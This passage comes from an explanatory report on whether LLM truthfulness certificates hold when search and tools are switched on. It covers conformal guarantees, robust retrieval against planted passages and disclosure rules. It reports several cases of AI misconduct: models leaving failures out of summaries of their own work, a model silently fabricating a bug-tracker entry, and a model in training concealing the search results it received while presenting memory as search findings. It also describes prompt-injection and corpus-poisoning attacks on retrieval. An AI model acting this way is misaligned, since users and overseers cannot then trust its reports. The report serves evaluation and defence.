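In another test, Anthropic asked models for the exact command to run a program that they had never seen in training. The models had no tools to look it up, so they should have said that they did not know. Opus 4.8 almost always did, and it failed less than a tenth as often as Opus 4.7.

Anthropic distinguishes "factual" hallucinations (errors about the world) from "situational" ones (errors about the model's own circumstances). Closed-book question sets measure only the factual kind, so a model could earn a closed-book certificate on history questions and still claim to have searched the web when its search tool is down. To cover such cases, the certificate's definition of error would have to include false claims about using tools.

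### What remains when search stops

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) taught two small Qwen2.5 models to search and run calculations, using a method that rewards each step separately. The models kept their closed-book ability, although Yin and colleagues' results might suggest that training a model to use tools makes it worse without them.

Simpler methods reward every step of an attempt that ends in the right answer, including searches that did nothing. Kumar and colleagues trained part of the model to estimate, at each stage, the probability *V* that the final answer would be right. The credit for a step is the change in that estimate:

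$$\text{credit for a step}=V_{\text{after}}-V_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.3 before a search, 0.7 once the results arrive and 0.4 after the model summarizes them poorly. The search scores 0.4 and the summary scores −0.3, regardless of the final answer. If the model already knew the answer, a search would barely change the estimate, so it would score close to zero.

The larger model, with 7 billion weights, learned to search selectively. It used a tool on 97.8% of the questions it could not answer unaided, but on only 38.6% of those it could. A comparison model trained by an existing method used a tool on 82.6% of the questions it could answer unaided, and got fewer of them right (77.2% versus 87.0%). The standard for "could answer" was lenient: at least one right answer in five attempts before training.

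Kumar and colleagues then removed the tools and compared the model's scores before and after training. Its score changed from 74.2% to 74.3% on MMLU, a broad exam, from 91.6% to 91.4% on school mathematics, and from 58.7% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA. The smaller model's scores changed by no more than 0.3 points.

A model that keeps this ability can still score lower when its tools are removed. The original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36% without tools on the study's five main sets of questions, and the trained model averaged 55.5% with them. If training changed closed-book accuracy on those sets as little as it did on the standard tests, switching off the tools would lower the trained model's average by about 20 points.

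A product's overall error rate depends on how often search is unavailable. If search fails on a share *u* of questions, and the model answers them anyway, then

$$\text{error rate}=(1-u)\,e_{\text{on}}+u\,e_{\text{off}}$$

In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok 4 had an error rate of about 3.2% with search and 48.8% without. At those rates, its overall error rate would exceed a 5% limit if search were unavailable for more than about 4% of questions. A product could stay within the limit by withholding answers during an outage, but it would answer fewer questions.

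The gap between the two rates varies with the questions and the model, and should be widest for models that researchers built to know very little. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names of people, places and organisations in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. The model could still learn grammar and reasoning, but not facts about most named things. When someone uses the model, a program replaces the names in the question and any supplied text in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

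For each such model, the researchers trained an ordinary model of the same design on the same text with the names left in. The table compares a pair with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 20 billion word-pieces. LAMA contains simple facts, and SQuAD contains questions about passages from Wikipedia.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no text supplied | 33.8% | 3.7% |
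| LAMA, text supplied | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, no text supplied | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, text supplied | 49.8% | 56.7% |

A buyer who saw only the results with supplied text would choose the knowledgeless model, which recalls almost nothing when the text is missing. Commercial models recall far more, but only a closed-book test can show how much. The scores don't show how many false statements the knowledgeless model would make without the text, because they treat wrong answers and refusals the same.

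The model also did well when it had to find its own text through a standard Wikipedia search. A version trained on 10 billion tokens answered 44.9% of real Google queries correctly and abstained on 19%, while its ordinary counterpart answered 35.7% correctly and abstained on 11%.

The results are less clear when the model could choose whether to search. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Cohen and colleagues report that the model searched 49% of the time and scored 61.7%. Even if every search led to a right answer, the model would have had to answer about a quarter of the other questions correctly from memory, far more than it recalled on LAMA or SQuAD. The score probably excludes questions the model declined, in which case it overstates how many the model could answer in practice.

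### Tools that fail, and reports that leave it out

During an outage, the search tool may still appear to work but return nothing useful. Kumar and colleagues simulated this with 200 questions that the original models had answered at least once without tools. They forced the trained models to call a tool, then replaced its output.

| What the tool returned | Larger model right | Smaller model right |
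|---|---|---|
| Real search results | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| A passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

Useless text did more harm than an empty result for both models, but the differences were small. With an empty result, the larger model answered only five fewer of the 200 questions correctly, which could be chance. The models could also rely on what they had learned, because the researchers had chosen questions within their abilities. A model asked about yesterday's election could not do this if its search returned nothing.

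Kumar and colleagues scored only the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models told users that the search had failed. A user who believes the search succeeded may trust an answer that came from memory.

Anthropic tested this kind of omission in programming by giving Claude models records of sessions in which something had gone wrong, such as a failed test or a missing feature, and asking them to summarise the work. Some requests praised the work first. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic calls this a five-fold reduction, but by its own figures the reduction is more than seven-fold. The sessions were shorter than many real ones, and the models were summarising work they had not done.

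In a related test, Anthropic gave models ordinary computer tasks that they could not complete as asked, such as tagging a bug tracker entry that did not exist. The model should have reported the problem, but it could instead create the entry and tag it without telling the user. Opus 4.8 took this kind of shortcut less often than any earlier Claude model.

Neither of Anthropic's tests involved web search, but the same omission could occur when a page fails to load. The model might write the missing part of its answer from memory, and the user would not know which claims the model had checked.

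A model can also conceal the results of a search that worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case from a version of the model still in training. An automated auditor played both the user and the search engine. According to the model's instructions, the user would not see the search results. The model searched for news about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and the auditor returned invented reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model replied that it was "looking at recent developments", then gave a cheerful summary of the field from memory and never mentioned the reports.

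The model ignored the reports, which kept a falsehood out of its answer. But the answer did not reflect what the search had returned, and it presented remembered material as search results. A grader who checked only whether the statements about interpretability were true might have passed it.

Anthropic's explanation is that the model had learned to ignore prompt injections, which are text planted in a page to manipulate a model. Researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity associated with ignoring such text and with "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic describes this case and a similar one as isolated, and saw no evidence that the training had caused wider deception.

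However, Anthropic also found the same internal patterns in several transcripts from a random sample of the model's training. In its example, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. The model was right to ignore it, and Anthropic notes that staying silent about a planted instruction may often be desirable.

In a search-enabled product, true but surprising news can resemble planted text. If the model discards it without comment, the user gets an out-of-date answer even though the search found the right one. A list of the pages consulted, such as the one OpenAI's interface keeps, would not reveal the error, so a tester would have to compare the answer with the text the search returned.

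## Statistical guarantees and when they carry over

The tests described so far measure error rates in specific configurations. Statistical theory can turn such a test into a guarantee about future questions. The upper bound in the certificate example does this by counting a fixed system's errors. Conformal prediction, which underlies most guarantees for systems that retrieve documents, instead adjusts the system's outputs until the error rate meets a target the developer has chosen.

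### Conformal prediction with nine questions

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard procedure. The developer sets aside some questions with known answers, called calibration questions, and gives each a score that is high when the system is badly wrong. If the system assigns a probability to each candidate answer, the score can be 1 minus the probability it gave to the right one. Nine calibration questions might produce these scores, in order:

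0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70, 0.95

With *n* calibration questions and a permitted error of α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a permitted error of 20%, that is position 8, so the threshold is 0.70. The system then returns every candidate with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.30. If someone asks who New York's mayor is and the system gives Zohran Mamdani 55% and Eric Adams 35%, it returns both names.

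The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer})\ge 1-\alpha$$

If a new question comes from the same source as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The set contains the right answer if the new score is among the lowest eight, which has an 80% chance of happening.

The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are poor, but the sets then become large and unhelpful. The 80% is also an average over all questions, so the system could succeed on 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones.

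The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only nine calibration questions, there is a 5% chance of getting a threshold that succeeds on less than about 57% of new questions. With 1,000, that figure rises to about 78%. A truthfulness certificate needs a stated confidence level for the particular threshold chosen, so the developer has to set a stricter threshold than the average guarantee requires.

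### Exchangeability

The argument about ten places assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. In practice, the calibration questions must resemble the questions users ask, and the system must stay the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 textbook, derives the guarantee from this assumption without assuming any particular distribution for the data.

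Switching search on violates the assumption even if the questions stay the same, because the old scores came from a different system. After reading an outdated profile, the model might give Adams 90% and Mamdani 8%, and the closed-book threshold would then exclude Mamdani, the correct answer. Switching search off also violates the assumption, so the developer has to calibrate each configuration separately.

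*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) measured the effect of a mismatch between calibration and test claims. Its method returns one set of passages that support a claim and another that contradict it. For example, for the claim that fewer than 40,626 people had confirmed coronavirus infections on a certain date, one Wikipedia revision supported it with a count of 40,625 and another contradicted it with a count of 40,627. When calibration and test claims came from similar data, the sets included a valid passage about as often as intended, or more often. Under a distribution shift on the FEVER claims dataset, they did so up to 12.7 percentage points less often than intended.

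The guarantee also assumes that the search found a valid passage. If it missed every useful page, no threshold can recover one. Jenkins and Cardei therefore warn that including the available evidence does not establish the truth.

For longer answers, a developer can use the same approach to delete doubtful claims. A program splits the answer into claims, scores each one and removes those that score below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold so that the remaining claims are all true in, say, 90% of answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that this guarantee failed when the data shifted or when they added distractors. Strict targets also produced many empty answers, which count as true because they contain no false claims.

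When the calibration set is small, a strict target can make the filter sensitive to individual questions. The 60-question experiments in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) use 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. For a 95% target, the formula gives position 30 of 30, so the most difficult calibration question alone determines the filter. The study averages its results over 100 splits, but they all use the same 60 questions.

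### TRAQ: dividing the permitted error

Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, applied conformal prediction to both retrieval and answering. A developer who permits 10% error might allow 4% for retrieval and 6% for answering. TRAQ then chooses a set of passages that includes the most relevant one at least 96% of the time. For each passage, it builds a set of answers that includes a right one at least 94% of the time if the passage is the relevant one. It combines these answers into a single set. A failure requires at least one of the two steps to fail, so

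$$P(\text{the final set lacks a right answer})\le 4\%+6\%=10\%$$

Any split that adds up to 10% gives the same guarantee. TRAQ searches for the split that produces the smallest sets, which made its sets 16.2% smaller on average than those of a simplified version.

TRAQ assumes that the relevant passage is among the top results and that at least one of the model's sampled answers is correct. Li and colleagues retrieved 20 passages and sampled 30 answers per passage, and they tested only questions that met both assumptions. If 30% of a product's questions did not meet both, the guarantee over all questions would fall from 90% to 63% (0.7 × 0.9).

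The test's definition of a right answer was also lenient. Li and colleagues accepted any answer whose word overlap with the reference scored above 0.3, so "John Adams", which scores 0.5 against "Eric Adams", would count as right.

Even when TRAQ's guarantee holds, it applies to a set of answers, so a user who receives both "Mamdani" and "Adams" still has to find out which is right. A product that gives one answer therefore can't treat TRAQ's 10% error limit as a limit on how often that answer is wrong.

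### How the retriever can break the guarantee

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, tested a conformal filter for passages on 13 sets of questions. They chose a threshold intended to accept 90% of the correct passages, then counted how often the filter accepted at least one of the top ten passages. If the assumptions held, it should have done so for about 90% of questions. Most sets came close, but two sets of financial questions reached only 61.4% and 75.8%.

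Geissler and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limit of ten passages. The calibration scores came only from correct passages that reached the top ten, so the threshold reflected only the searches that had succeeded. Reordering the passages with a second model caused the opposite problem, pushing incorrect passages out of the top ten and making acceptance higher than expected. A developer therefore needs to calibrate again even after changing only the ranking method.

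Filtering with an unsuitable threshold also made the answers worse. On the set with the 61.4% result, the share of answers that a judge model rated consistent fell from 65.3% without the filter to 49.7% with it. On another set, where the search engine did well, filtering raised the share from 53.0% to 59.5%.

Geissler and colleagues also state that an accepted passage has at least a 90% chance of coming from the right source. Their method only controls the share of correct passages that are accepted, with a target of 90%, so this claim doesn't follow. Suppose a search returns 10 correct and 90 incorrect passages. A filter that accepts 9 of the correct passages and 45 of the incorrect ones meets the target, but only 17% of the passages it accepts are correct.

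### C-RAG: when retrieval lowers the bound

The method in *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a certificate. It measures a fixed configuration's average risk on calibration examples, then calculates an upper bound on the risk at a stated confidence level (90% in the experiments).

The bound could apply to wrong answers, but Kang and colleagues' experiments are not evidence about truthfulness. They measured risk as 1 minus ROUGE-L, a score for how much of a reference text's wording an output reproduces in the same order. If the reference is "The mayor is Zohran Mamdani", the false output "The mayor is Eric Adams" has a risk of 0.4, while the correct output "Mamdani" has a higher risk of about 0.67.

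Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval lowers the bound with high probability under certain conditions. The table compares these conditions with those of an ordinary search-enabled model.

| Condition in the proof | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The model has one layer, and each retrieved example is a single token | Unrealistic, since commercial models have many layers and web pages are long |
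| The retriever separates matching from non-matching examples better than chance, with little variation | Plausible for common subjects, doubtful for obscure ones |
| The model pays some attention to every matching example and predicts better than chance without retrieval | Plausible for many questions, but not for events after training |
| The knowledge base contains enough examples of even the rarest answer | Unrealistic for facts that appear on only one or two pages |
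| Matching examples carry the right answer | Fails when a relevant page is false or out of date |

For the fourth condition, the formulas require at least five examples of the rarest answer, and usually many more. They require about 85 when the knowledge base has a million examples and the retriever's variation measure is 0.5.

The proof gives conditions under which retrieval should help, but real systems don't meet all of them, so the proof can't establish that retrieval will help a particular product. In the medical tests by Kim and colleagues, for example, ordinary retrieval made GPT-4o less accurate on one set of exam questions.

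C-RAG also gives a bound on the error rate when users' questions differ from the calibration questions. It depends on the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. If half the calibration questions concern recent events but 64% of users' questions do, the distance is about 0.1. With a measured error rate of 5%, the bound is then about 13%, before allowing for sampling error. At a distance of 0.2, it is about 24%. These bounds cover the worst possible change of that size, so the actual error rate may be much lower. But the developer has to know the distance, which is hard to estimate if the new questions differ in ways nobody has measured.

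### Certifying only the answers a system gives

A system can meet a stricter limit on its error rate by withholding doubtful answers. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) presents a certificate for such systems that several organisations can calibrate together. Hospitals, for example, could each send counts of answers and errors, with random noise added to protect privacy, instead of sharing patients' questions. The certificate limits the error rate among accepted answers and requires the system to accept at least 5% of answers.

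Before the analysis, the researchers set a main target of 10% errors and a secondary target of 20%. No system met the 10% target in any test. On RAGTruth, a set of model answers that people have checked against source texts, none met the 20% target either. On questions from HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers, the method issued a 20% certificate in all 200 trials without privacy noise. That fell to 183 trials with moderate noise and 11 with more noise.

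Those HaluEval certificates without noise covered only about 14% of the answers, because the system withheld the rest. About 5 of the roughly 45 answers it accepted on new questions were wrong. With so few answers, the true error rate could be as high as 24%, so this check doesn't confirm that the rate stays within the 20% limit.

The method has an explicit allowance for a mismatch between calibration and use. Let *a* be the share of answers accepted, *e* the error rate among them, *t* the target and *m* the mismatch, meaning the largest possible difference in the probability of any event. Leaving out sampling error and privacy noise, the certificate requires

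$$a(e-t)+m\le 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad e\le t-\frac{m}{a}$$

The more answers a system withholds, the less mismatch its certificate can tolerate. With a target error rate of 20% and 14% of answers accepted, a mismatch of 1 percentage point lowers the permitted error rate to about 12.9%. Above 2.8 points, no certificate is possible, even if every accepted answer in calibration was right.

### A guarantee against a few planted pages

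The methods above assume that the pages available in use resemble those available in calibration, but an attacker can break that assumption. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which instead assumes that an attacker controls only a limited number of the retrieved passages but can put anything in them.

In its simplest version, the model answers separately from each passage and the most common answer wins. Suppose a search returns ten passages and an attacker can add one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked passage. If six of the answers from the nine remaining original passages name Mamdani, two name Adams and one is "I don't know", Mamdani leads by four votes. The planted passage can add only one vote to Adams, so it cannot change the result. In general, the result is safe if the lead among the original passages is larger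 than the number of planted passages.

Free-text answers may express the same fact in different words, so RobustRAG counts keywords rather than whole answers. It writes a final answer using only the keywords that meet a frequency threshold. To certify a question, the tester works out every set of keywords that could meet the threshold under attack and checks that each set leads to a correct answer.

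For long answers, another version combines the model's word-by-word predictions from separate passages. When the top candidates for the next word are close, it uses the word the model would choose without any passages, since planted text can't influence that choice. How well the model answers without passages thus directly affects this version.

On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and ordinary retrieval answered 69%. Xiang and colleagues proved that RobustRAG would answer at least 38% correctly whatever the attacker wrote, while ordinary retrieval had no guarantee. They mainly tested the case where one passage in ten was planted. In simulated attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacker's success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The guarantee is therefore much more conservative than the measured results, but it also covers attacks nobody has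 tried.

Xiang and colleagues point out that useful passages must outnumber malicious ones for the guarantee to hold. In the bixonimania experiment, the only pages about the invented disease were fake, so a vote would have favoured the fakes. The guarantee also depends on the number of passages rather than authors, and one propagandist can publish the same story on many sites. If most honest pages are out of date, the vote favours the outdated answer.

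Two newer methods have similar aims. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages that look like outliers in another model's internal representations. Its guarantee also requires an honest majority and assumes that the attacker has no access to that other model. *PRA-RAG* (2026) avoids generating a separate answer for each group of passages. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, it was 71% accurate on one set of questions, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

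### The simplest transfer bound

None of these methods starts with a closed-book certificate and derives a limit for the same model with search. A simple calculation can do so if a tester knows how many outcomes search changes. Let *L* be the share of all questions that the model gets right without search and wrong with it, and *R* the share for which the reverse happens. Questions with the same outcome both times don't affect the difference, so

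$$e_{\text{on}}=e_{\text{off}}+L-R$$

and therefore

$$|e_{\text{on}}-e_{\text{off}}|\le L+R$$

The two error rates can differ by at most the share of questions on which one configuration is right and the other wrong.

In Kale's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, search made 33 correct answers wrong and corrected 295 wrong ones, so at least 328 of the 783 outcomes (41.9%) changed. The true number may be higher because these counts leave out the 102 questions on which Haiku did not search. If a tester knew only that a certificate limited closed-book errors to 5% and that search changed 41.9% of outcomes, the tester could guarantee an error rate with search of at most about 47%.

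Haiku became much more accurate, because nine in ten of the changes were repairs. The bound is so loose because it treats repairs and losses alike. Haiku's share of changed outcomes also can't be applied to a model with a 5% closed-book error rate. Such a model would get only about 39 of the 783 questions wrong, so search could not repair 295 answers, as it did for Haiku. The share has to be measured on the certified model.

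### What paired testing adds

Paired testing means putting the same questions to both configurations and recording each pair of outcomes. It separates losses from repairs and measures the difference between the configurations more precisely than two tests on different questions would.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong without search. With search, it corrects 5 of those answers but gets 10 others wrong, for a total of 55 errors. The error rate rises by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 1.3 points. If the two results had come from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the interval would be about −1.5 to 2.5 points.

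The same results provide a new certificate for the search-enabled configuration. That configuration made 55 errors in 1,000 questions, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 6.8% with 95% confidence. Because this limit comes from a new measurement, it doesn't depend on the old certificate carrying over.

A tester can also use the transfer bound without knowing the right answers. If both configurations give the same short answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so only questions with different answers can change the error rate. Suppose the certified limit on the closed-book error rate is 6.3%, and the two configurations differ on 20 of 1,000 questions from the same pool. With 95% confidence, they differ on less than about 2.9% of the pool. Adding the two figures gives a limit of 9.2% on the new configuration's error rate. The confidence in this limit is at least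 90%, because each figure has a 5% chance of being too low.

This shortcut is most useful for small changes, such as a new instruction or a minor index update. Turning search on usually changes too many answers for the resulting limit to be useful.

### A bound by parts

A tester can also build a limit for a search-enabled model from the separate ways it can fail. If the model searches and answers wrongly, at least one of three things has happened. The search did not return the needed text, it returned false text, or it returned adequate and true text that the model misused. The error rate is therefore at most the sum of their probabilities:

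$$e_{\text{on}}\le P(\text{missing})+P(\text{false})+P(\text{misused})$$

If needed text is missing for 6% of questions, retrieved text is false for 2%, and the model misuses good text for 3%, the error rate is at most 11%, the sum of the three.

This counts every question with missing text as an error, although the model may still answer correctly. If the model's error rate on those questions is *c*, the first term becomes *c* × *P*(missing). With *c* at 40%, the term falls from 6% to 2.4% and the total to 7.4%.

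A closed-book test is informative only about *c*, and its overall error rate may underestimate *c* because the questions on which search fails are often about obscure subjects. The unhelpful pages that search returns may also change the model's answers. Testing the model on those questions, with the unhelpful pages included, would give a better estimate.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a similar split to estimate whether a single claim is true:

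$$P(\text{true})=P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful})+P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

An unfaithful claim must come from what the model learned in training. For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues therefore remove the retrieved text and calculate the probability the model assigns to the claim's wording. Suppose 90% of a product's claims are faithful, and 97% of the faithful claims and 60% of the unfaithful ones are true. Then 93.3% of the product's claims are true, and closed-book performance is relevant mainly to the 60% accuracy rate for unfaithful claims.

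Kale's results for Haiku show how small the closed-book part can be. The table's figures are estimates that apply the annotators' breakdown of a sample of errors to all the wrong answers on older facts.

| Source of error | Share of the 783 questions | Test that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered wrongly without searching | 2.8% | Closed-book, approximately |
| Poor query | 13.0% | Search |
| Poor or outdated sources | 6.2% | Search |
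| Good source, misused | 3.3% | Supplied documents |
| Total | 25.3% | |

The breakdown counts both missing text and false text as "poor sources". Still, a closed-book test directly measures only about a ninth of the errors Haiku makes with search, even though all the questions are about facts from before Haiku's training ended.

Each part also needs its own sample and confidence level. Three limits that each hold with 95% confidence guarantee only 85% confidence for their sum, so the tester would need about 98.3% for each to reach 95% overall. This makes the combined limit looser than one from a direct test of the whole system with the same number of questions. Testing the parts separately helps later, when only one part changes and the tester can measure just that part again.

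### New indexes and adversaries

A new search index and an attacker can both change the text a model reads, but they affect the guarantees differently.

| Guarantee | After a change of index | If someone plants false pages |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets and filters, including TRAQ | Needs new calibration with the new index | Can fail if the pages were absent during calibration |
| C-RAG | Needs new calibration, because its allowance covers changed questions, not a changed knowledge base | Can fail for the same reason |
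| The federated certificate | Can hold if someone can show that the mismatch is small | Can fail, because nobody can limit the mismatch in advance |
| RobustRAG | Needs a new calculation for each question | Holds up to the assumed number of planted passages |
| Transfer bound | Needs a new count of changed answers | Can fail if the count came before the attack |
| Bound by parts | Needs new rates for missing and false text, though the misuse rate may carry over | Needs a limit on how often false text appears |

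Except for RobustRAG's, these guarantees concern averages, so they protect poorly against a targeted attack. If an attacker plants pages about a question that accounts for one in 10,000 queries, the overall error rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. A 5% limit could still hold even if everyone who asked that question got the attacker's answer.

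## What test reports, laws and certification schemes say about tools

Readers can rely on a truthfulness result only if they know which configuration it describes. Developers describe their tests in the system cards or model cards they publish with new models. Laws and private certification schemes add requirements, but these rarely specify whether a result applies with search, without it, or both.

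### System cards from three developers

The table compares recent cards on this point: Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). The last row covers a launch post, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

| Model | Factuality test | Tools during that test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Four sets of factual questions | None |
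| GPT-6 Astra | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None in the results table | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None in the results table | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | A "fabrication rate", with no figure | Those of Antigravity, Google's coding product |

Anthropic is the clearest about tools, stating that Claude Opus 4.8 had no web search or other tools on any of the four sets. Opus 4.8 gave the smallest share of wrong answers of the six Claude models compared, mainly because it declined more questions. Anthropic's tests of search are in the capabilities chapter, so the factuality results don't show how often Opus 4.8 gives a false answer when it can search. A later card, for Claude Mythos 5.1, also uses closed-book questions. Anthropic found that this model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

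Anthropic also tests models on a set of 500 prompts in which the user refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation. The model should ask for the missing material instead of inventing its contents. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7, though the difference could be due to chance.

Unless it states otherwise, Anthropic tests the final version of the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI ran its tests for deceptive answers without the standard instructions that all its own products give the model, which are meant to prevent such answers. One test gives the model a task that needs search when the search tool is unavailable, then checks whether the final answer mentions the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two models, but it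 doesn't measure how either behaves in ChatGPT, where the model receives those instructions.

In another test in the same card, OpenAI gave models office tasks with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These outcomes were mistakes such as unauthorised payments, not false statements. Still, a tester who measured the effect only on Sol and assumed it was the same for Astra would have greatly overestimated it.

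Google labels each result with the tools used, at least for some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without tools and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0%. With search and code, Opus scored 53.1% and Gemini 51.4%, so readers can see that the order reversed. But the Gemini 3.7 Flash model card mentions false statements only in a warning that the model may hallucinate, as such models generally do.

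Google publishes factuality results elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search part of FACTS and 35% fewer on the closed-book part. But every model uses the same search interface in the search part, so the result doesn't measure Gemini with Google's own search.

There is also no single product to match. Google sells Gemini 3.1 Pro through seven channels, including the Gemini app, a programming interface and NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies. The fabrication rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes from only one of its channels, Antigravity. On a coding test called SWE-sweep, Neon scored 12.8% in a simple test program and 39.0% in Antigravity. If the surrounding software can triple a coding score, it may well change the fabrication rate too.

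According to the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, hallucination rates fell by more than two thirds. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the 217-page report often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean. Google's older *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is more precise about the product. It states that all the Gemini scores came from the Gemini app, and that Google compared them only with models that had no additional tools.

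Even a careful description can be wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic corrected the token budget stated in the Opus 4.8 card from one million to unlimited. A certificate would need a public list of corrections, as the Astra and Opus 4.8 cards have.

### What EU law and NIST require

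The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a truthfulness certificate, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI that courts use to research facts and law, and AI used in hiring. Most general assistants are not included. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws.

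Under Article 15, accuracy levels and the metrics used "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use". The Act sets no maximum error rate and requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on accuracy. A search outage is one such circumstance, so a provider that declared only the accuracy with search on would probably fail to meet this requirement.

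A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a court's research assistant passed its assessment while reading only a fixed library of decisions, and the provider later gave it access to the live web. This would probably count as a substantial modification if the provider had not planned for it in the initial assessment and it made the assistant less accurate. If another organisation made the change, that organisation would take on the provider's duties.

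The definition is harder to apply to changes in the web itself. New pages can lower a system's accuracy even if nobody changes the system, but the Act refers to a change "to an AI system". New pages alone may therefore not trigger a new assessment, though the provider must still keep accuracy consistent over the system's life.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree that their tests will "match the expected use context", including the tools and surrounding software a model is likely to have. That is the right rule for a truthfulness test, but the code applies it to tests for severe risks, namely weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. A developer could therefore comply fully and still test everyday factual accuracy only without search.

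NIST's guidance in the United States is also voluntary. Its draft on automated benchmarks, issued for comment in January 2026, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's broader *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks organisations to demonstrate performance under "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and to document limits on "generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed". A closed-book score offered as evidence for a search product would not meet the first request and would need a warning under the second.

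### A private scheme and an advertised error rate

AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents, covers false output. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, created it. A certified company must have safeguards against hallucinated answers. Outside experts must test the agent for hallucinated answers and test its use of tools at least every three months. The certificate lasts a year.

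AIUC-1 avoids the main weakness of the system cards because its tests cover the company's agent rather than the underlying model. It requires safeguards and regular tests but does not certify that the error rate is below a stated figure. The company itself must decide which changes between tests need formal approval. If it switched to a new search provider without that approval the day after a test, customers could be using an untested configuration for nearly three months.

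Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' records for doctors and nurses, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied this, and the two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine.

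The settlement bound Pieces for five years. If it advertised such a figure, it had to disclose what the figure meant and how it had been calculated, or else have an independent auditor substantiate it. Those two disclosures correspond to the definition of error and the test method in a certificate. The arithmetic shows why they matter. To establish with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester who finds no severe errors at all still needs about 300,000 summaries:

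$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00001)}\approx 300{,}000$$

Someone also has to check every summary against the patient's record. Even a valid rate would apply only to summaries of supplied records, not to medical questions the model answers from memory.

### When the model finds the test's answers

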